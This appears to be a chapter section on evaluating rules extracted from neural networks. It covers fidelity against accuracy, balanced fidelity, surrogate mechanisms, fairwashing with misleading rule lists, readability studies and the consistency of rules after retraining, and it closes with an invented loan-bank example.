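Fidelity reaches at least 90% with 16 variables on spam, style and toxicity, and with 32 on film reviews. On tweets and sarcasm, it stays below 90% even with 64. Fidelity does not depend much on how J-Miner reads the hidden layers. On four of the tasks, features from sparse autoencoders averaged 91.7% fidelity, compared with 89.9% for the named variables, but someone would still have to work out what those features mean.

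The variables' names can also mislead a reader who takes them literally. On average, a variable's name occurred in the text in only about 10% of the cases where the variable was on. In the tweet "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", for example, the variable "amazing" is on because of "soooo". The rule still classifies the tweet correctly, since "bad" and "worse" outweigh "amazing". Likewise, "not bad" in one of the formulas means only that J-Miner didn't detect the variable "bad".

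### Summary or mechanism?

A rule can predict what a network does without describing how the network does it. Sawant and Krejčí make this point about probes, simple classifiers trained on hidden activations, noting that finding information in a layer doesn't show how the network uses it. For example, in a network where units h₁ and h₂ always have the same value and the output is h₁, the rule "if h₂ is on, the output is 1" has 100% fidelity even though h₂ has no effect on the output.

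Gao and colleagues found that their rules matched the classifier better with partly wrong values of the 16 variables than with the real ones. They trained a small separate model to predict the variables from the text, then applied the same fixed rules to its predictions. The model got all 16 right for only 18% of texts, yet average fidelity rose from 88.8% with the real values to 91.1%. When they also trained the model to imitate the classifier's decisions, its predictions of the variables became worse overall and fidelity rose to 93.3%. Most of the changes in the variables moved the rule towards the classifier's answer, much like leakage in a concept bottleneck.

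In another check, the researchers looked at the 281 texts the classifiers got wrong. J-Miner's rules repeated 66.2% of these errors. When the researchers kept the same variables but fitted the weights to the correct labels, the rules still repeated 63.7%. The weights therefore contain little that is specific to the classifiers, and whatever the rules capture of their errors comes mostly from the variables.

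The digit rules of Odense and d'Avila Garcez raise the same doubt. The two researchers tested their most complex final-layer rules on 1,000 images altered to fool the network. The network got every image wrong and the rules got 376 right. Odense and d'Avila Garcez see this as a possible defence against such attacks, but it also means the rules and the network disagreed on at least 376 of the images, although the rules match the final layer almost perfectly on unaltered images.

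Part of the reply is that a summary can be useful. Gao and colleagues call their rules approximations of one classifier on one kind of data, and suggest using them to check for misleading cues before anyone relies on the classifier. They also have some evidence that the variables reflect more than a finished decision. In layer 14, the position where the classifier will give its answer agreed with the final decision on only 55–60% of film reviews, tweets and comments, while rules that used 16 variables from the rest of the text in that layer already agreed on 83–89%.

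The objection applies only in part to some methods. NeSyFOLD's rules make the final decision, so they are the mechanism for that step, and the objection concerns only the earlier layers. The rules for attention heads use scores calculated from the head's weights, so they describe operations the head performs. But they simplify these operations by considering one pair of features at a time, whereas a head adds up the effects of many.

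Interventions can decide between the two readings. The most direct kind is activation patching, which replaces part of a network's activations with values from another input and checks how the output changes. The experiment that replaced one model's activations for "Germany" with another's for "France" was a test of this kind. In the example with h₁ and h₂, changing h₁ changes the output but changing h₂ does not, which refutes the rule as a description of the mechanism.

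Gao and colleagues intervened on the text instead. For each text, they found the variable with the largest effect in the rule and deleted the words that had turned it on. The classifier's score moved in the direction predicted by the rule 61% of the time on average, compared with 48% after deleting the same number of random words. For film reviews the figure was only 51%. In one toxic comment, deleting "dark" and "shameless" reversed the classifier's decision. The variables evidently have some connection with what the classifier responds to, but deleting words can change many variables at once, as the researchers acknowledge. NEUROLOGIC's masking is even less direct, since it tests which words a hidden unit depends on but not whether the network's answer depends on that unit.

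A more precise test of J-Miner would leave the text unchanged and remove only the direction for "bad" from the hidden activations. If the rule describes the mechanism, the classifier's score should rise for texts where "bad" was on, by an amount consistent with the variable's weight, and stay about the same for the others. If the score does not change, the classifier may still use "bad". In a network whose output is the larger of h₁ and h₂, for example, switching off either unit has no effect as long as the other is on, even though the network uses both. One would have to switch off "bad" together with any variables that could replace it, such as "worse", before concluding that the classifier does not use them.

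## Measuring fidelity, accuracy and readability

Most comparisons of extraction methods rely mainly on fidelity, accuracy and the number of rules. These measures go back to Andrews and colleagues, who proposed four criteria for judging extracted rules. Zhou gives the usual way of measuring each. Here R(x) is the rules' output on an input x, N(x) is the network's output and h(x) is the correct output.

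| Criterion | Usual measure |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of test inputs with R(x) = h(x) |
| Fidelity | Share of test inputs with R(x) = N(x) |
| Consistency | Whether rules from different training runs classify the test inputs the same way |
| Readability ("comprehensibility") | Number of rules, and number of conditions per rule |

El Mekkaoui and colleagues add completeness, the share of inputs that the rules cover. It matters for methods whose rules leave some inputs uncovered, as the rules Thrun proved for the robot arm did.

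### When high fidelity means little

Suppose a network flags 50 of 1,000 payments as fraud and passes the rest. The one-line rule "pass every payment" agrees with the network on 950 of them, so its fidelity is 95%, although it contains no information about what the network treats as fraud.

Calculating fidelity separately for each of the network's answers exposes this. The one-line rule scores 100% on the payments the network passes and 0% on those it flags, so its balanced fidelity, the average of the two, is 50%. Another rule set matches the network on 40 of the 50 flagged payments and 912 of the other 950. Its ordinary fidelity is 95.2%, hardly better than the one-line rule's, but its balanced fidelity is (80 + 96) / 2 = 88%.

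Even 88% can mislead. These rules flag 40 + 38 = 78 payments, and the network flags only 40 of those. Anyone who assumes that the network would also flag a payment the rules flagged is wrong about half of the time. Publishing all four counts is safest, because readers can then work out whichever share they need.

Fidelity also depends on the choice of test inputs. If rules match a network's outputs on 99% of ordinary inputs and 60% of unusual ones, their fidelity is 97% when one input in 20 is unusual and 79.5% when half of them are. A fidelity score therefore means little without a description of the test inputs.

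Two rule sets can also have the same fidelity and contradict each other. If each disagrees with the network on a different 5% of inputs, they disagree with each other on 10%. Even rule sets with perfect fidelity can contradict each other on new inputs. Take again the loan applicants who have either both a job and a salary or neither, and a network that approves those with both. "Approve if the applicant has a job" and "approve if the applicant has a salary" both score 100%, but they give opposite answers for an unpaid trainee and imply different advice for a refused applicant. Testing more applicants of the same kind would not help to choose between the rules. One would have to run the network on someone who has only a job or only a salary.

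### Where the network is wrong

Whenever the network makes an error, the rules must either repeat it and lose accuracy or correct it and lose fidelity. Zhou calls this the fidelity-accuracy dilemma.

The size of the conflict is easy to calculate. Let a be the network's accuracy. Every disagreement costs the rules some fidelity, and it can gain them accuracy only where the network is wrong. It follows that

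fidelity + accuracy of the rules ≤ 1 + a

If a network is right on 90% of inputs, the fidelity and accuracy of the rules extracted from it can add up to at most 190%. The rules can have 100% fidelity and 90% accuracy, 90% fidelity and 100% accuracy, or 95% of each.

Zhou encountered the problem with his own extraction algorithm. One configuration gave high fidelity and moderate accuracy, another gave moderate fidelity and high accuracy, and he could not choose between them using the four criteria. He proposes deciding the purpose of extraction first. People who use a network only to get an accurate, readable model should ignore fidelity, while those who want to understand a particular network should ignore accuracy. For the second group, rules that are more accurate than the network are undesirable because they do not show how the network works.

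Whether fidelity or accuracy matters more depends largely on whether the rules or the network will make the decisions. If a bank replaces its network with the rules, their fidelity to the network no longer matters. If the bank keeps using the network, rules that correct its errors misdescribe the decisions that people have most reason to dispute. MofN's promoter rules corrected most of their network's training errors, so they are a good replacement for the network but explain it poorly.

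But leaving out one measure entirely goes too far, because people who want to understand a network will usually want to know how many of its errors the rules repeat. When there are only two possible answers, this number can be calculated from the fidelity and the accuracies of both the network and the rules, as in the calculation for TREPAN's trees.

### A close copy that predicts badly

One might expect rules that closely match a good network to be good predictors themselves. Eshbaugh tested this in *Faithful to What?* with a very simple surrogate, a single weighted sum of the inputs. The networks predicted amounts instead of classes, so he measured fidelity as

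R² = 1 − (mean squared difference between surrogate and network) / (variance of the network's outputs)

A perfect copy scores 1, and a surrogate that always gives the network's average output scores 0. The same formula measures accuracy when the true values replace the network's outputs.

On a dataset of medical insurance costs, the surrogate's fidelity was 0.92. These were the accuracies:

| Model | R² for the true costs |
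|---|---|
| Network | 0.87 |
| Weighted sum fitted to the data | 0.78 |
| Weighted sum fitted to the network (the surrogate) | 0.67 |

The surrogate did worse than a model of the same form trained without using the network. Eshbaugh explains this by attributing the network's advantage to the part of its function that no weighted sum can express. For example, smoking might raise costs far more for older people than for younger ones. This part can account for only 8% of the variation in the network's outputs and still be the reason the network does better.

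That explains why the surrogate falls short of the network, but the weighted sum fitted to the data can't express that part either. If both sums come from ordinary least squares on the same people, they are identical unless the network's errors follow a linear trend of their own. The surrogate may therefore have copied a systematic error, such as costs that are too high for the old and too low for the young. (Differences between the samples used for fitting and testing could also contribute.)

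Another test used California house prices. Eshbaugh trained the network only on the middle 80% of incomes, then compared it with a surrogate both on that range and on the lowest and highest 10%. Errors are root-mean-square, so lower is better.

| Incomes | Fidelity (R²) | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
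| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.84 |

Fidelity fell by more than half at low incomes, although the network predicted prices there almost as well as before. At high incomes fidelity did not change, but the network's error nearly doubled and the surrogate became more accurate than the network. Someone monitoring only fidelity would have looked for a problem at low incomes and missed the rise in the network's error at high incomes.

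### Rules that make an unfair model look fair

A company that faces complaints about its model has a motive to pick whichever extracted rules look best. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) defines its title as promoting the false impression that a model respects ethical values such as fairness. The paper describes a hypothetical case in which a group of people sue over a model's decisions and the company presents a readable set of rules instead of the model.

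Their program, LaundryML, searches for rule lists that minimise

(1 − β) × disagreement with the model + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

Unfairness here is the difference between two groups in the share of people who get a "yes". A higher β gives apparent fairness more weight in the search, and λ keeps the lists short. The researchers generated 50 lists for each of 12 settings, kept those that were at most half as unfair as the model, and chose the one with the highest fidelity. The source models in the table are random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, but the program needs only a model's answers and also worked on a small neural network.

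| Task | Model's unfairness | Rule list's unfairness | Rule list's fidelity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 (women and men) | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8 |
| Reoffending within two years (by race) | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8 |

The rule list for incomes appears less than half as unfair as the model, yet agrees with it on nine people in ten. An auditing tool that ranks inputs by influence placed gender second for the model and last for the rules. The rule list for reoffending is a much less convincing imitation of its model, giving a different answer for one person in four.

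Rules can have high fidelity to a model without reproducing the gap between its approval rates for men and women. Suppose a model approves 30% of men and 17% of women, and half of the applicants are women. Rules that copy every decision, except that they also approve a further 13% of all the women, would approve both groups at the same rate. They would differ from the model on 6.5% of applicants, so their fidelity would be 93.5%. If only one applicant in ten were a woman, it would be 98.7%.

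Explanations of single decisions are even easier to manipulate, because the rules have to match the model on only one person. Aïvodji and colleagues studied 2,634 women whom the income model had rejected and whose neighbourhood, the most similar tenth of the group, showed a clear gap. For each woman, the program found a rule list that gave her the same answer as the model and was perfectly fair within her neighbourhood.

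In those experiments, fidelity tended to be slightly lower for people outside the group that was suing, which suggested a way to detect fairwashing. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, found that this would seldom work. They used four datasets, four kinds of source model, including deep networks, and four definitions of unfairness. They give full figures only for logistic regressions fitted to be at most half as unfair as the source model. Fidelity was above 92% for incomes, 96% for bank marketing, 81% for reoffending and 90% for credit card defaults. Credit card defaults were an easy test because the source models' unfairness was never above 0.04, whereas the reoffending models had gaps between racial groups of 0.24 to 0.28.

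The explanation's fidelity and unfairness were similar for people it had not been designed for. Testing against other models didn't reveal the manipulation either. One explanation built for a deep network had 95% fidelity to that network and 93–95% fidelity to three other kinds of model trained for the same task.

A simpler check is to calculate the model's unfairness directly from its decisions and people's group membership, without any rules. Anyone who can calculate fidelity already has those decisions. As another safeguard, Aïvodji and colleagues suggest searching for the fairest and least fair explanations at a given fidelity. If the two differ widely in fairness, the apparent fairness of any one explanation is weak evidence about the model. The range was wider for predictions of income than for predictions of reoffending.

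### Counting rules and reading them

Readability is the hardest of the four criteria to measure, so researchers mostly rely on counts. For decision trees, *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) lists the depth, the number of nodes and the number of leaves, where each leaf corresponds to one rule. Which count matters depends on the reader. In a tree with 64 leaves, six conditions may be enough to explain any single decision, but someone checking the whole tree has to read all 64 rules.

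Counts are also hard to compare between different kinds of model. *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) compared methods for summarising a random forest, all under the same limit on complexity. The most compact one needed two to five decisions, while another reached 671 in one simulation. A third, GUIDE, often made no splits, but its whole model was then a regression equation, so a count of decisions understates its complexity. Counts overstate the complexity of M-of-N rules when people write them out in full, as with TREPAN's single test that stood for about 40 million conjunctions.

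According to *What makes classification trees comprehensible*, algorithms that take readability into account usually measure it only by model size, which can produce models too simple to be accurate or comprehensible. The alternative is to test readability by giving people rules and seeing what they can do with them.

In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (2011), Huysmans and colleagues had participants solve problems using decision tables, binary trees, ordinary rules and oblique (weighted-sum) rules. Participants were significantly more accurate, faster and more confident with the tables, and found them the easiest to use. A full decision table lists every combination of conditions with its outcome, so the reader only has to find the right entry. The 2-of-3 loan rule takes eight entries in a full table, compared with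 three conjunctions or a single M-of-N rule. The easiest form to use may therefore be the longest, at least when there are few conditions, since each additional yes-or-no condition doubles the size of a full table.

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured which kinds of length slow readers down. They wrote rule sets about the meals and medicines of imaginary aliens so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. They recruited 900 people online and kept the 367 who passed the practice questions and didn't stop for minutes at a time. Participants had the rules in front of them as they made a recommendation, checked someone else's, or decided whether changing one fact would make a recommendation right or wrong. The table shows how much longer correct answers took.

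| Change | Medicines: extra seconds | Meals: extra seconds |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more term in each conclusion | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more newly defined concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| A question about a changed fact instead of a recommendation | 9–21 | 14–20 |

Repetition had no statistically significant effect. Each newly defined concept, a combination of conditions that the rules use as a unit, slowed participants about as much as five or six extra lines did. Participants were also 8 to 13 seconds faster when the combination stayed inside the longer lines than when it had a name and a line of its own, although Lage and colleagues note that one might have expected the opposite.

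This is relevant to methods such as Trieu and Son's, which keep a network's hidden units in the rules. Each unit is a new concept for the reader, usually without a meaningful name. But the rule sets in the experiment were small, with at most five concepts and at most ten lines, not counting definitions. Rules that need a few definitions are still preferable to the 9,150 rules DeepRED produced for an exclusive-or.

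The kind of question significantly affected how often people were right, but none of the changes to the rules did. People made the most mistakes on questions where one fact changed, which is unfortunate because a refused applicant is likely to ask what they would have to change. Nearly 60% of the recruits did not qualify, so the results describe people who can already read rules fairly well.

More recent studies suggest that people can use rules correctly and still dislike them, or predict a model's output without understanding the model. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) tested four ways of presenting models for loans and fraud: an equation, a "directional" rule, and two forms based on points. With every form, 92–100% of responses correctly identified how a given condition affected the prediction. Preferences differed by profession. People in finance and risk management chose the directional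 rule in 57% of assessments and a points system in 29%, while AI researchers chose them in 18% and 72%. The format that AI researchers prefer may therefore be the wrong one for a bank.

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants received explanations of an AI's decisions at four levels of correctness, then predicted its decisions and stated its rule. Fourteen stated the rule correctly when the explanations were fully correct, 17 at 85%, four at 70% and two at 55%. The errors did no visible harm at 85% correctness, but few participants stated the right rule at 70% or below.

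When the explanations were fully correct, 23 people predicted at least 80% of the decisions, but only 12 of them could state the rule. Nine stated a wrong rule and two reported no pattern. These 11 people were much like a surrogate with high fidelity but the wrong conditions. A readability test that measures only predictions will count them as having understood the rule.

### Rules after retraining

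Networks in use get retrained, and the extracted rules may change each time. Zhou's version of consistency compares the outputs of rule sets from different training runs, so one can calculate it like fidelity, by finding the share of test inputs on which each pair of rule sets agrees and averaging these shares over all pairs.

Two rule sets can give the same answers but use different conditions. If one training run produces "approve if the applicant has a job" and the next produces "approve if the applicant has a salary", consistency on the data from the earlier example is 100%, but the advice to applicants has changed. It is therefore also worth reporting how often the same conditions recur, as Barbiero and colleagues did for their entropy-based layer.

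Decision trees are especially prone to such changes because each test determines which examples the later tests have to separate. Suppose a test on income matches the network's answers for 80 of 100 applicants and a test on collateral matches them for 79. Replacing two or three applicants can put collateral ahead. The tree then starts with collateral, and every test below it may change too.

Some differences between sets of extracted rules come from the networks rather than the extraction method. If two trained networks agree on only 90% of inputs, rules that describe each network perfectly will also agree on only 90%, as they should. To separate the causes, one can first extract rules several times from the same network, using different samples of inputs, so that any variation comes from the extraction. Repeating this with networks retrained from new random weights, and then with networks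 trained on resampled data, shows how much variation each change adds.

There is little direct evidence on whether a retrained network would yield the same rules, because most papers report an average over several runs without comparing the rules. Among the fairness experiments, the closest result is from Aïvodji and colleagues, who applied an explanation to other models and found that it kept a fidelity of 93–95%. An old rule set may therefore still match a retrained network well, but a new extraction might not produce the same rules.

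### A report card for eight rules

This invented example uses the measures together. A bank's network decides on loans for 1,000 test applicants, half of them women, and refuses 100. It makes the right decision for 920 of the 1,000. Someone extracts eight rules for refusing a loan from the network and approves every applicant to whom none of them applies. The last column shows the scores for the single rule "approve everyone".

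| Measure | Eight rules | "Approve everyone" |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 95% | 90% |
| Fidelity where the network refuses | 70 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Fidelity where the network approves | 880 of 900 | 900 of 900 |
| Balanced fidelity | 84% | 50% |
| Accuracy (the network's is 92%) | 91% | 88% |
| Network's errors repeated | 60 of 80 | 50 of 80 |
| Refusals, women and men (the network's are 12% and 8%) | 9.6% and 8.4% | 0% and 0% |
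| Agreement between rule sets after retraining | 93% | 100% |
| Refusals that two such rule sets share | 55 of 90 | None to share |
| Conditions per rule | 2.5 | 0 |
| Readers who can tell what would reverse a refusal | 14 of 20 | Not applicable |

The one-line rule does well on several of the usual measures. It has 90% fidelity and perfect consistency, treats women and men alike, and could not be shorter. But the rows about refusals show that it is useless as an explanation.

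The second row matters most to a refused applicant, because the rules would have approved 30 of the 100 people whom the network refused and so cannot explain those 30 refusals. The last row also matters, since six of the 20 readers could not work out what would change a refusal.

A bank that plans to replace the network with the rules can skip the fidelity rows and look at accuracy, where the rules score one point lower than the network. The bank should also fit eight rules directly to its past loan records, because if those reach 91% too, the network has contributed nothing.

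The network's own refusal rates are the important figures for a regulator. They differ by four points between women and men, but the extracted rules unintentionally reduce that gap to 1.2 points. If one of the eight rules must hold without exception, no row in the table is enough to establish that, and the bank needs a proof.

The 93% agreement after retraining is also weaker than it looks. Two rule sets that each refuse 90 of 1,000 applicants can agree on 93% of them with only 55 refusals in common. More than a third of the people refused under one set would then get a loan under the other.

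Finally, the 70% in the second row comes from just 100 refusals, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from 60% to 79%. The bank can narrow this range with little effort, because measuring fidelity requires only the network's answers, which it can get for any old application in its files. It doesn't need to know who would have repaid, as it would to measure accuracy. With 1,000 refusals, the margin of error would shrink to about three points either way.
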